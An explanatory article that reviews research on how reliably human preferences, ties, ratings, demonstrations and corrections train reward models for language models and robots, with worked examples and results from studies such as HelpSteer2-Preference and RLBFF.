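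Some researchers collect degrees of preference but don't use them. *WebGPT* (2021), an OpenAI project on answering questions with a web browser, recorded preferences on a scale from −1 to 1. For training, the researchers labeled ties 0.5 and, for all other comparisons, kept only which answer was preferred.

They may not have lost much. A plain choice between two close answers contains 64% of the information in a numerical estimate of the gap with the same noise. The same calculation gives an upper limit for richer sets of options, assuming that people use each option at the ideal point:

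| Options | Share of the information |
| --- | --- |
| A or B | 64% |
| A, tie or B | 81% |
| Much or slightly better, for either answer | 88% |
| The same four options and a tie | 92% |

The first one or two extra options provide most of the possible gain, so asking for ten degrees of preference would add little even if everyone used them perfectly.

People use degrees of preference differently, as they do rating scales. An annotator's harshness still cancels out, but their stretch, or how widely they spread their scores, doesn't. Suppose a typical person says "much better" when the gap is at least 1 point. If the stretches from the well-being survey apply here, someone with a stretch of 1.6 will say it when the gap is at least about 0.6, and someone with a stretch of 0.4 only when it is at least 2.5. Extreme responding, which varied between countries in the music study, would have a similar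 effect.

Personal differences between annotators therefore affect degrees of preference less than they affect ratings, but more than they affect plain choices. A developer could adjust for how often each annotator says "much better", as long as annotators receive random batches of pairs. In the small memory study, people were more likely to prefer the same answer again if they had first called it "much better" rather than "slightly better", but this result doesn't show whether they chose the same degree again.

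### The crowd's average

In a 2025 ICML paper, Liu and colleagues worked out when finer labels help. Their main assumption is that the labels are right on average. If 70% of people would choose A over B, the average label for that pair should be 0.7, even if individual labels are far off. They appeal to the "wisdom of the crowd", the finding that the average of many people's guesses about a quantity can be very accurate.

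Under this assumption, finer labels contain less noise. Suppose 60% of people would choose A. Labels of only 1 and 0 then have a variance of 0.24. If 80% of people instead call a tie, recorded as 0.5, and 20% choose A, the average is still 0.6 but the variance is only 0.04. Liu and colleagues prove that finer feedback lowers the Rademacher complexity, which measures how easily a type of model can fit random noise. Lower complexity gives a better guarantee that performance on the training data will carry over to new data.

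Their experiments compared reward models trained on plain choices, three levels of preference, five levels and exact probabilities. Models trained on finer labels performed better, both on data like the training data and on different data. Other experiments varied the share of tied pairs from none to all, and including some ties helped. Ties can only supplement other data, because a model can fit a dataset made up entirely of ties by giving every answer the same score.

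The labels in these experiments came from an existing reward model, not from people, and the researchers generated them in a way that made the assumption true. The results are good evidence that finer labels contain useful information, but they can't show that annotators would supply it.

The assumption is also doubtful for real preferences, because how strongly people prefer an answer isn't the same as how many people prefer it. Suppose 90% of people slightly prefer an answer without a typo and 10% slightly prefer the other. If "slightly better" counts as 0.6, as in an example in the summary of *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, the average label is 0.58 (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4) instead of 0.90. The reward model will then greatly underestimate how often people choose the answer without the typo. More annotators won't help, because the error comes from the number assigned to "slightly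 better".

### Allowing a tie

If annotators can't mark a tie, they have to choose between answers that seem equally good to them. At best, those choices are random. At worst, they follow a shared habit, such as choosing the answer on the left or the longer one. Shuffling the positions turns a preference for the left into noise, but it can't remove a preference for length.

A tie button lets annotators truthfully report no preference, but it also makes it easy to avoid reading the answers. Standard agreement checks may not catch this. In the study by Bansal and colleagues, 31% of pooled comparisons were ties, and the agreement measure counted half a match when only one of two verdicts was a tie. Someone who called every pair a tie would have scored about 65% agreement with the pooled comparisons, slightly more than the 62.7% that real annotators achieved against the majority. A better check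 is to include some pairs in which one answer is obviously worse.

Annotators also differ in how small a gap they call a tie. The Rao–Kupper model, an extension of Bradley–Terry, can allow for this:

P(A over B) = e^s_A / (e^s_A + θ × e^s_B)

The chance of B over A has the same form, and the remaining probability goes to a tie. If θ is 1, there are no ties. Equally good answers tie a third of the time if θ is 2, and 60% of the time if it is 4. With enough judgements from each person, a developer could estimate a separate θ for everyone, so that one annotator's tendency to choose ties doesn't make answers look more similar than they are.

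Developers often let annotators mark ties but discard them before training, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. Allowing ties probably still helped, because it kept some random choices from being recorded as wins and losses. But discarding ties exaggerates small differences. If 30 people prefer A, 20 prefer B and 50 call a tie, A wins 60% of the remaining judgements. If each tie counts as half a win for both answers, A wins only 55%, and the Bradley–Terry gap between the answers is about half as large. A reward model trained without the ties could learn that a feature of an answer, such as a joke, matters a lot when most people didn't care about it.

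Counting ties as half a win can hide disagreement, because an average label of 0.5 can mean that everyone is indifferent or that half the annotators strongly prefer A and half strongly prefer B. *Diverging Preferences* (2025) found that standard reward models fail to account for this kind of disagreement, which often concerns style. If the dataset keeps each annotator's choice, a developer can see whether to treat two answers as equally good or offer different answers to different users.

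## How well do corrections and demonstrations show what people prefer?

When someone edits an answer or writes a new one, the developer has to infer their preference from the text, whereas someone who picks answer A over answer B states a preference directly, even if the choice was careless. The inference can be wrong even when people know exactly what they want, because they may not be able to produce it. Most of the research on this comes from robotics, where people teach a robot by moving its arm or steering it with a keyboard.

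### A choice from an unwritten list

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed treating every form of feedback as a choice. They assume that the person picks one option from a set and is more likely to pick a better one:

P(option c) = e^(β × r(c)) / (the sum of e^(β × r) over all the options)

Here r is the reward, or how good an option is by the person's own standards, and a reward function assigns a reward to every option. The developer looks for the reward function that best explains what people did. β is the reliability parameter. People with a β of 0 choose at random, and people with a very high β almost always choose the best option. With two options, the formula is the Bradley–Terry model with the gap between their rewards multiplied by β.

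Each form of feedback comes with a different assumption about the options.

| Feedback form | Options the person could have chosen | What the choice implies if they never make mistakes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pairwise comparison | The two routes on show | The chosen route is at least as good as the other |
| Correction | Every push they could have given the robot's arm | The corrected route is at least as good as the result of any other push |
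| Demonstration | Every route they could have shown | The demonstrated route is at least as good as any other |

A push moves the robot arm at only one moment, so the software also has to work out the whole route the person had in mind. Jeon and colleagues do this by bending the rest of the route smoothly towards the new point.

In one example, a robot has to cross a room with a rug in it. A comparison of two routes that both reach the goal can show that the person wants the robot to stay off the rug, but not whether they care about the goal. A demonstration shows both, because the person could have led the robot somewhere else. A correction shows about as much about the rug as a demonstration does, but nothing about the goal, because every corrected route still ends there.

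β has no natural unit. Doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β, so a β of 2 for comparisons and 1 for demonstrations means something only if both use the same scale of rewards. It also describes only random error. Someone who makes the same mistake every time can have a high β for the wrong reward function.

### Five routes past a laptop

Suppose a robot has to carry coffee past a laptop by one of five routes, numbered by their distance from the laptop. The person has a favourite route, and every other route loses one point for each step away from that favourite. The software starts by treating five reward functions as equally likely, one for each possible favourite.

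If a skilled person demonstrates route 1, the software can rule out four of the five reward functions. If the same person compares routes 1 and 5 and picks route 1, the software can rule out only two, those whose favourite is route 4 or 5. The favourite could still be route 1, 2 or 3. If it is route 3, routes 1 and 5 were equally good and the person picked one at random.

The table shows what happens as skill falls. Information is in bits, and it takes 2.32 bits to tell five equally likely possibilities apart.

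| β | Chance of demonstrating the favourite route | Information from one demonstration | Information from comparing routes 1 and 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 99% | 2.23 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 56% | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| 0.2 | 27% | 0.035 | 0.054 |

With a β of 0.2, the person hardly does better than the 20% they would get by guessing, and a comparison provides about 50% more information than a demonstration. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) found the same reversal in simulations of a robot crossing a grid. Their explanation is that someone who chooses badly among many options often picks one that reveals little about what they want, such as route 3 here. The designer of a comparison can leave those options out.

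The designer has to pick a good pair, though. At the same β, comparing routes 2 and 3 provides only 0.007 bits, a fifth as much as the demonstration.

### Why people produce things they don't prefer

People's corrections and demonstrations can differ from their preferences for several reasons, and asking someone to repeat a correction or demonstration would reveal only some of these reasons.

| Source of error | Example | Would a repeat reveal it? |
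| --- | --- | --- |
| Limited skill | A writer wants a funny answer but can't think of a joke | Partly, because clumsy attempts vary but missing knowledge doesn't |
| Awkward controls | Someone steering a robot arm by keyboard overshoots | Usually |
| Unstated alternatives | Someone takes the long way round because they haven't noticed the short one | No |
| Stopping at "good enough" | An editor removes a false claim and leaves a dull opening | Not if they stop at the same point |
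| Anchoring on the machine's draft | An editor keeps a joke that they would never have written themselves | Not if the draft is the same |

In *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, Bıyık (2022) attributes poor demonstrations to people's mental limits and the difficulty of controlling robots remotely or moving their many joints. These are problems of skill and controls, which better equipment or practice could reduce.

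Unstated alternatives are harder to handle because the developer has to guess what the person considered. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can lead to the wrong reward function. Some methods rely on strong assumptions. In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024), for example, when a simulated person replaces a robot's action with a better one, the software marks every other action in that situation as unacceptable. A real person may have named the first safe action that came to mind without rejecting the others.

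Editors change a draft too little when they stop at "good enough," knowing the text could be better, or when they become anchored to the draft and come to like what was already there. Developers could test for both by giving people different drafts for the same prompt. If the edited versions differ as much as the drafts did, they reflect the drafts more than the editors' preferences.

Even a perfect demonstration can mislead if people want a machine to behave differently from how they do. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey et al., 2020) cites a 2017 study which suggests that people want a self-driving car to drive more timidly than they do. A car that learned from its owner's driving would then drive more boldly than the owner wants, even if the owner drove consistently.

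### Estimating reliability separately for each form

Researchers often set β to 1 for every form of feedback, or leave it out of the formula, which has the same effect. Ghosal and colleagues instead estimated β by giving people a known goal, collecting their feedback and finding the value that best explained it. They then used that value to interpret feedback about a goal that the software hadn't been given.

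Setting β too high does the most harm. Suppose a person's favourite is route 1 but they demonstrate route 3 by mistake. Software that assumes a β of 5 will calculate that route 3 is about 22,000 times as likely as route 1 to be the favourite. With a β of 0.2, the ratio is only 1.3, and a few more demonstrations can correct the mistake. Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise erring on the low side.

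That advice works for interpreting feedback but less well for deciding what to ask. In one simulation, comparisons were very reliable (β = 10) and demonstrations very unreliable (β = 0.1). Software that assumed a β of 1 for both underrated comparisons when choosing its questions, so it learned noticeably worse.

A fitted β can also partly make up for people's systematic mistakes. In simulations, it helped when people were short-sighted or cared only about the most intense moment, but not when they were too optimistic about what would happen. Even where it helped, it often did much worse than a method that was given the exact bias.

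The researchers then tested seven people, who each gave five comparisons and five demonstrations for each of five goals. People compared routes almost perfectly, so estimating β made little difference for comparisons. It helped with demonstrations, and helped most when the software could choose between comparisons and demonstrations.

This is good evidence that β should differ between forms, but not that demonstrations are generally less reliable, because the researchers deliberately made the controls for demonstrations slippery. The participants were also pursuing assigned goals. This kind of calibration measures how well people carry out a goal, so it would miss the driver who wants a more timid car.

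### Combining the forms

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues combined demonstrations with comparisons in nine video games. The system first imitated an expert player, then improved by learning from comparisons of clips less than two seconds long. Most of these comparisons came from a program that had access to the game's score, not from people.

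Combining demonstrations with comparisons beat imitation alone in most of the games, and adding demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. Comparisons alone achieved nothing in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, two games that require a lot of exploration, because the system never found good behavior and so people had only bad clips to compare.

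Weak demonstrations made the system play worse. In the racing game Enduro, the expert played relatively badly, and the system did better without the demonstrations. In some runs, the researchers also recorded the expert's clips as preferred to the system's early play, without asking anyone. This helped in the games with a lot of exploration but hurt in Breakout, where the expert never used the best tactic, sending the ball behind the wall.

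In three games, systems that learned from people's comparisons did clearly worse than those that learned from the program's. In Montezuma's Revenge, this was partly because people penalised the character's death, which the game's score does not do. People may have been judging reliably, but with a slightly different goal in mind.

Bıyık and colleagues also start with demonstrations, then choose each comparison to settle what the demonstrations left uncertain. In simulations, a system learned as much from one demonstration and 10 comparisons as from 30 comparisons alone in a driving task, 35 in a moon-landing task and 20 in a robot-arm task. One demonstration therefore replaced 10 to 25 comparisons.

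More demonstrations did not always help. With the robot arm, learning was slower with three demonstrations than with one, though still faster than with none. Bıyık and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of demonstrating that task well. A planning program gave the demonstrations, so the result can suggest how poor demonstrations affect learning but not how often people give them.

The researchers also had 15 people teach a real robot arm to reach a goal without hitting a block. Each person taught it once with five demonstrations, and once with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. Participants thought the robot did the task better when they had combined a demonstration with comparisons. The researchers had chosen those amounts so that a simulated teacher would do about equally well either way, which suggests that people's demonstrations were worse than the simulated ones. Many participants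 struggled with the keyboard controls.

Part of the failure came from the software's inference rather than from bad steering. In several cases, the software learned from the five demonstrations to put too much weight on avoiding the block. In a test with the block closer to the robot than in training, the robot then didn't head for the goal.

Bıyık and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, demonstrations should come before comparisons, and Jeon and colleagues found the same order best in their tests. Ghosal and colleagues argue against a fixed order because the most informative type of feedback depends on how reliable the person is. With the five routes, starting with a demonstration makes sense for someone with a β of 5 but wastes effort for someone with a β of 0.2.

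Mehta and Losey (2022) added corrections in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*. Their method assumes that the person's route is better than slightly altered versions of it, not that it is the best possible route. The software generates the altered versions and learns to score the person's route above them. Even this weaker assumption can fail, because smoothing out a shaky movement might improve it.

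In Mehta and Losey's simulation, every version of the method received six pieces of feedback. Two demonstrations, two corrections and two comparisons taught the robot better than six pieces of any one form, or three each of any two. Among the rest, corrections alone and corrections with demonstrations did best. Mehta and Losey explain that the simulated person gave all the demonstrations at the start but made each correction after seeing what the robot had learned. The advantage of corrections may therefore come from their timing, and demonstrations given one at a time might have done as well.

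In a study with 15 people, the full method produced better results than three older methods on one task, and better results than two of them on the other two tasks. The methods differed in how they learned as well as in the feedback they used, so the study can't show which form of feedback was more reliable. It does show that corrections make sense only when most of the robot's movement is already right. Participants using two of the older methods could correct part of the movement, but after two demonstrations the robot was still so far from what they wanted that they kept demonstrating the whole task.

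### How much effort each form takes

*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) compared the effort of choosing between two robot movements with the effort of physically guiding a robot's arm to correct its behaviour. Effort was measured with a standard workload questionnaire, on which higher scores mean more work.

| | Comparisons | Physical corrections |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physical demand | 3.8 | 31.7 |
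| Overall workload | 17.4 | 24.2 |
| Workload without physical demand | 20.1 | 22.7 |

Only the difference in physical demand was statistically significant. Comparisons required less physical effort, but there is no good evidence that they required less thought. Each column describes 12 people. The two groups took part in separate studies, so other differences between the studies could have affected the scores.

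The same research suggests that people make errors in both comparisons and demonstrations because they can't attend to everything at once. Someone guiding a coffee cup around a laptop may forget to keep it away from a person. The 12 participants who made comparisons had four goals to balance. When the robot told them which goal it was uncertain about, the software recovered the reward function more accurately, and they found the questions easier. However, one participant wasn't sure how much weight to give that goal against the others.

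Making too many comparisons can also be exhausting. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026) studied ten adults with partial or complete paralysis who watched videos of a robot preparing a meal. The participants used three methods to give their preferences about the robot's speed, its distance from them and how often it should notify them.

| Method | Average time |
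| --- | --- |
| Choosing settings on a questionnaire | 4 min 10 s |
| Describing in their own words what they would change | 6 min 16 s |
| Comparing pairs of settings | 30 min (the limit), with about 41 of 153 pairs done |

At that pace, all 153 comparisons would have taken nearly two hours. Participants also found comparisons the most tiring method. But the study required every possible pair, and a system that chose its questions the way Bıyık and colleagues' does would need fewer. Shankar and colleagues didn't test demonstrations or corrections, which might be impossible for someone who can't move a robot's arm. They also didn't compare the robot behaviour each method would have produced, so the study measured how much effort the methods took but not how reliable they were.

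### An edited answer as a preference

In the model of Jeon and colleagues, recording an edited answer as preferred to the original assumes that the person chose between only those two answers. That is much safer than assuming that they chose the best of all possible edits. If an annotator removes the false claim about the sea from the answer about the blue sky, they probably prefer the new version to the old one. But they may not like everything they left in, and the edited answer may be no better than a different answer that was right from the start.

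An edit does not always improve an answer. Annotators who have to edit every answer will sometimes change one that was already fine, and an editor can add a mistake while fixing another. Other readers may also not share the editor's preference. If annotators edit only when they want to, the unedited answers are ambiguous, because the annotator may have been satisfied or just busy.

The direct test is to show other people the original and corrected text without saying which is which. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu did something close to this in *Can AI Writing Be Salvaged?* (2024). Professional writers edited 1,057 paragraphs of mostly creative writing by language models, and other professionals largely preferred the writer-edited text. This result supports treating skilled edits as preferences. It is weaker evidence about ordinary annotators, who may edit less well, or ordinary readers, who may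 not share professional writers' dislike of clichés.

How much the instructions let people change also matters. Research on grammar correction distinguishes minimal edits, which fix only the errors, from rewrites that also make a sentence more natural. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (Ryu, Jo and colleagues, 2026) tested automatic measures of correction quality against people's pairwise judgements. One common measure, ERRANT, scores a correction by how closely its edits match those in a reference correction. Across twelve correction systems, ERRANT scores had a correlation of 0.39 with people's rankings. When the researchers added two sets of fluent human rewrites, the correlation fell to −0.58.

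This is probably because people ranked the rewrites highly while ERRANT penalised them for departing from the reference. With only 14 sets of corrections, two additions can change a correlation a lot, but the direction of the change is clear enough. An annotator told to change as little as possible may leave out improvements that they and other readers would have liked.

### Do people prefer what people write?

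The same result shows why agreement is hard to measure for written demonstrations. It is easy to check whether two people comparing A and B chose the same one, but two people who each write an answer will almost never write the same thing, and their answers can be equally good while sharing few words. Measuring agreement by word overlap would therefore make demonstrations look very unreliable for reasons that have little to do with preferences.

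A developer could instead train one reward model on answers from half the writers and another on answers from the rest, then correlate the two models' scores on a fixed set of new answers. This correlation, a form of split-half reliability, would measure whether the two groups of writers teach the same preferences, although it would also depend on how well the reward models learn.

Developers can check the validity of demonstrations by testing whether people prefer them to a model's answers. By 2021, people often preferred the model's answers. In OpenAI's 2020 summarization project, people preferred a small model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, though the human writers were Reddit users summarizing their own posts, not annotators. WebGPT is a closer test because its human answers were demonstrations, and people preferred the best model's answers to them 56% of the time.

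If a developer had recorded every WebGPT demonstration as preferred to the model's answer, as Ibarz and colleagues did with the expert's clips, more than half of those labels would have been wrong. Models have improved a lot since then, so assuming that people prefer the demonstration is probably even less reliable now for everyday questions. The assumption may still hold where the writer is an expert and the model makes mistakes, so it is worth checking separately for each kind of task.

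WebGPT's best model generated many answers to each question, and a reward model trained on human comparisons picked one. A person who wrote a single answer might well have preferred the model's answer to their own, so the writers' preferences weren't necessarily unclear.

The largest gap in this evidence is the lack of data on test–retest agreement. The robot experiments measured how well a robot learned or how hard people worked, not whether someone would give the same demonstration or correction a week later. The writing studies compared finished texts, not two attempts by the same person. Neither provides a figure to compare with the 68% of comparisons that people repeated in the small memory study. Researchers could get one by asking people to edit the same draft twice, several weeks apart, and then compare their two versions. If people couldn't choose between the versions, their edits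 were consistent in quality, even if the wording differed.

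## Which form of feedback trains the better model?

Developers collect feedback to train models, so they could compare forms of feedback by training a model on each and keeping the better one. This is a sensible way to choose a product, but it tests reliability only indirectly, because training can compensate for unreliable feedback or fail to make good use of reliable feedback.

If 70% of people would choose answer A over B, and careless mistakes reverse one label in five at random, A wins 62% of the labels (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2). A reward model can still learn that A is better, but A's lead over an even split has shrunk from 20 percentage points to 12, or 60% of its original size. For close pairs, the model needs about 1/0.6², or 2.8, times as many labels. A form of feedback with random errors in 20% of its labels could therefore train an equally good model on the same budget if each label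 cost about a third as much as an error-free one.

The training method can matter more than the feedback. Wang and colleagues, who collected both ratings and comparisons for HelpSteer2-Preference, trained a chatbot with two reinforcement learning algorithms, using the same reward model and prompts. One version scored 58.6 and the other 85.0 on Arena Hard, a benchmark in which a language model judges the answers. When the budget is small, picking pairs for the information they add also produces better data, according to *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025).

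The evaluation can also favour one model. Bansal and colleagues' comparison-trained reward model, for example, lost its lead once people rated the answers. Wang and colleagues had a similar problem with RewardBench, which tests how often a reward model scores the better of two answers higher. In its Chat-Hard category, their best model came within 2.2 points of a rival on questions people had labelled. On questions GPT-4 had labelled, it trailed the rival by 11 to 19 points, possibly because the rival's training data included GPT-4's judgements.

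### Six types of feedback in ten simulated tasks

In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025), Metz, Geiszl and colleagues trained reward models on six types of feedback in ten simulated environments. Six environments involved moving a body, such as a running cheetah or a swimmer, one involved a robot arm, and three involved driving. Each dataset had 10,000 clips of up to 50 time steps, except for the two descriptive types of feedback, where it had 10,000 groups of similar moments. The researchers made five datasets to check that the results didn't depend on one sample.

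| Feedback type | What the reward model learns from | How it learns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rating | A clip and its score from 1 to 10 | Matches the score, minimising squared error |
| Comparison | Two clips, one marked as better | Scores the better clip higher, using Bradley–Terry |
| Demonstration | An expert's clip and a clip of random behaviour | Scores the expert's clip higher, using Bradley–Terry |
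| Correction | A clip and an expert's better version from the same starting point | Scores the expert's version higher, using Bradley–Terry |
| Description | A group of similar moments and their average reward | Matches the average, minimising squared error |
| Descriptive preference | Two such groups, one marked as better | Scores the better group higher, using Bradley–Terry |

A new agent then learned each task from the reward model alone. Other types of feedback matched or beat comparisons in several environments. The two descriptive types generally worked best, though demonstrations worked best on the swimmer. In some environments, including the swimmer and a four-legged "ant", agents did much worse with learned rewards than with the true reward. Metz and colleagues say the results challenge the "presumed superiority of comparative feedback".

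Reward model quality poorly predicted agent performance. For the ant, agents performed badly even though the learned rewards correlated closely with the true reward. For a simulated humanoid, the correlations were lower, but agents came close to expert performance, even when the reward model was trained on demonstrations. A likely reason is that such a model only has to distinguish expert from random behaviour. It may rank two mediocre clips wrongly, which lowers the correlation, but still steer an agent towards what the expert does.

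The researchers also added errors to the feedback. In the two environments they show in detail, the rewards learned from ratings and comparisons lost more of their correlation with the true reward than those learned from descriptions. Rewards learned from demonstrations started with a lower correlation and lost less of it. A moderate amount of error sometimes improved the agents, particularly with corrections. Metz and colleagues suggest that the errors kept the reward model from giving too much weight to pairs that were nearly the same.

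The study's main limitation is that no person gave any of this feedback. A program calculated the ratings, comparisons and descriptions from the true reward, and trained agents supplied the demonstrations and corrections. The researchers set the amount of noise, so the results show how each type of feedback performs at a given level of error, but not how many errors people make. Comparisons came from the same rewards as ratings, with noise added in a similar way, so the study doesn't test the usual argument for comparisons, which is that people compare more accurately than they rate.

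The simulation also favored several types of feedback. It left out comparisons between clips with nearly equal rewards, which people would find hardest, and kept a correction only if it improved on the original. The noisy demonstrations were an expert's movements with random disturbances, which differ from the movements of a person who doesn't know how to do the task. Descriptions had a large advantage in detail. If every clip ran to 50 steps, the 10,000 groups covered 500,000 steps, and each description gave the average reward for about 50 of them, while a rating gave one number for a whole clip. Nobody could look at a cluster of joint angles and state its average reward, and Metz and colleagues acknowledge that such feedback would be hard to collect.

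Averaging the reward models from all six types of feedback matched the best single type for the cheetah, but did no better than the average type for a two-legged walker. Combining types can therefore dilute good feedback, even though it can also correct bad feedback.

### Human ratings and comparisons of the same answers

HelpSteer2-Preference allows a fairer test with real annotators, because the same people rated and compared the same answers. The researchers collected both the ratings and the comparisons directly. In early experiments, they had converted ratings into comparisons, but the reward models trained on those comparisons were relatively weak. A study that derives its comparisons from ratings may therefore understate how useful comparisons are.

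The preference data needed heavy filtering. Annotators' raw preferences agreed at only 0.489 on a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more. Dropping outlying judgements and the 10% of pairs with the widest disagreement raised this to 0.843, and removing pairs with no overall preference raised it to 0.878. Wang and colleagues take the final figure as a sign of good reliability, but discarding disagreements raises the measured agreement in what remains. The 0.489 is a better guide to how consistently annotators reported the direction and strength of their preferences.

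About 6,800 pairs remained for training. All the reward models started from the same language model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. To train on ratings, the researchers used regression, meaning that the reward model learned to predict the helpfulness score. To train on comparisons, they used three versions of Bradley–Terry. One ignored how strong each preference was, one used it as a margin, and a new one multiplied the loss by it:

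loss = −m × log P(A over B)

Here m is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". A "much better" pair therefore counts as much as three copies of a "slightly better" pair, but the reward model's scores for the two answers don't have to differ by any particular amount.

| Training data and method | RewardBench score |
| --- | --- |
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Comparisons, ignoring strength | 91.5 |
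| Comparisons, strength as a margin | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, loss multiplied by strength | 92.7 |
| Ratings first, then comparisons with loss multiplied by strength | 93.7 |

The best model trained on comparisons and the model trained on ratings differed by 0.3 points, or roughly nine of the benchmark's 2,985 questions. Changing how the comparison loss used the strength of preference made a difference of 1.2 points. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters little as long as training uses everything the annotators recorded. The result fits that conclusion, but the annotators saw both answers while rating, and ratings of answers seen alone might have produced a worse model.

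Combining the forms scored 0.7 points higher than using ratings alone. The two other comparison losses gave no improvement over the ratings model they started from. The combined model had a second round of training and more labels, so some of its small gain might have come from extra data of either kind.

### How the ranking changed on newer tests

With one more adjustment, the combined model reached 94.1 and led more than 140 reward models on RewardBench in October 2024. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, say the benchmark is no longer useful for comparing top reward models, because the best already scored above 95% and reward models could exploit accidental clues, such as differences in formatting between correct and wrong answers to maths questions.

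On RM-Bench, a newer test, the model that had scored 94.1 got 70.7%. On the hard part, where the worse answer is longer or has more formatting, it chose the better answer less than half the time, worse than guessing. The human feedback hadn't changed, so the earlier score was weak evidence of whether the model could judge content separately from presentation.

HelpSteer3-Preference contains 40,476 comparisons by more than 6,400 annotators, and its creators dropped ratings from the dataset. One company supplied the annotators for general, science and coding questions in English, and another supplied those for questions in 13 other languages. The researchers trained a separate reward model on each part with the same loss, then used each model to train a chatbot.

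| Test | English comparisons | Multilingual comparisons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RM-Bench | 79.9% | 82.4% |
| RM-Bench, hard part | 71.1% | 80.0% |
| JudgeBench, on correctness | 73.7% | 69.4% |
| Arena Hard score of the trained chatbot | 87.0 | 69.8 |

Both columns use the same form of feedback, yet they differ far more than ratings and comparisons did in HelpSteer2-Preference. The reward model that did better on RM-Bench produced the weaker chatbot. The prompts used to train the chatbots also differed, so the reward models may not explain the whole gap. Answer length may explain some of it, because the English reward model was more biased toward long answers and the language model that judges Arena Hard may be biased toward them too.

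Combining all the data gave 78.5% on RM-Bench and 68.9% on JudgeBench, worse than either part alone. More comparisons don't necessarily help if different groups of annotators apply different standards. The instructions mattered too. Annotators judging code had to consider its comments and style as well as whether it worked. A reward model trained only on their choices scored 55% on JudgeBench's coding questions, where only correctness counts. The annotators may still have been reliable judges of what the instructions asked them to assess.

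Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) later returned to judging one answer at a time. In *RLBFF*, they trained reward models on yes/no judgements, such as whether an answer is clear. A language model extracted these judgements from paragraphs that people had written about individual answers, identifying each principle and whether the answer met it. The researchers kept a principle only if all three annotators had mentioned something similar, which reduced 1.2 million extracted judgements to about 100,000.

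The yes/no reward model scored 83.6% on RM-Bench and 76.3% on JudgeBench, while a Bradley–Terry model trained on the same prompts and answers scored 78.5% and 68.9%. But that Bradley–Terry model was trained on all of HelpSteer3-Preference and did worse than models trained on parts of it. Against the best comparison-trained model for each test, the yes/no model led by 1.2 points on RM-Bench and 2.6 on JudgeBench. The researchers also told the yes/no model which principle to apply to each type of question, and they gave the comparison model no such guidance.

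A simpler version, which has no list of principles and asks only whether an answer is helpful, is a fairer test of ratings. Trained on yes-or-no labels taken from annotators' ratings, this reward model scored 79.9% on RM-Bench and 71.4% on JudgeBench, slightly better than the matched comparison model. Judgements of single answers can therefore train a competitive reward model, at least where three people agree on the verdict.

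Yes/no questions may also be easier to answer consistently. *SoliReward* (2025), a paper on judging generated video, cites about 89% agreement for yes/no checklists. But if 80% of the answers are "yes", two people guessing at that rate would agree 68% of the time, and 89% agreement would correspond to a kappa of only about 0.66. The extraction in RLBFF added another source of error. When three people checked 126 extracted judgements against the original comments, a majority supported 88.9% of them, but agreement among the checkers had a kappa of only 0.447.

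### When only the order matters

Ratings can compete partly because training may not need the exact numbers. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, point out that a developer who generates many answers and keeps the best needs only a reward model that ranks them correctly. If three answers deserve scores of 1, 2 and 3, a reward model that gives them 1, 10 and 11 will pick the same winner.

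So Bradley–Terry isn't the only suitable method. Sun and colleagues also trained ordinary classifiers, which treat each answer separately and predict whether it won its comparison. In over 12,000 runs, they varied the language model, the number of labels and the annotators' error rate, which ranged from 5% to 38% as they changed the reliability parameter β. They then used each reward model to pick the best of 500 answers. Bradley–Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, and classifiers did better when more were. If annotators get roughly 20% of pairs wrong, as the small memory study suggested, the choice of method could change which feedback seems to work best.

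The argument removes the objection that people's rating scales have uneven steps. But pooling ratings from harsh and lenient annotators can still get the order itself wrong.

The size of the gap between two answers' scores also matters in some kinds of training. Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the original system. With a penalty weight of 1, the ideal system multiplies the original odds of A over B by e^(s_A − s_B), where s_A and s_B are the answers' scores. Gaps of 1 and 3 both rank A above B, but a gap of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7 and a gap of 3 by about 20. Sun and colleagues tested only selecting the best answer, so their experiments don't cover this case.

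They also found that comparing answers to different prompts trained better reward models than comparing answers to the same prompt, especially when answers to the same prompt were similar in quality. However, the preference labels came from an existing reward model, which scores every answer on one scale, whereas a person might have no sensible way to choose between a good poem and a good proof.

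Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, use the same idea to train on ratings. An earlier method divided the range of predicted rewards into bands, one for each rating, and pushed every clip towards the middle of its band. The new method, R4, takes one clip from each rating level, ranks the clips by their predicted rewards and compares those ranks with the ratings. If the ratings are 1, 2 and 0 and the predicted ranks are 0, 2 and 1, then

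loss = [(0 − 1)² + (2 − 2)² + (1 − 0)²] / 3 = 0.67

The loss falls to zero when the ranks match the ratings, however far apart the predicted rewards are. Ordinary ranks jump from one whole number to the next, so they provide no useful gradient for training. R4 therefore uses a smooth approximation.

Kharyal and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, R4's solutions are exactly the reward functions that rank every higher-rated clip above every lower-rated one. The most demanding assumption is that the ratings contain no errors. If someone rates a bad clip above a good one, their true reward function no longer fits the data perfectly.

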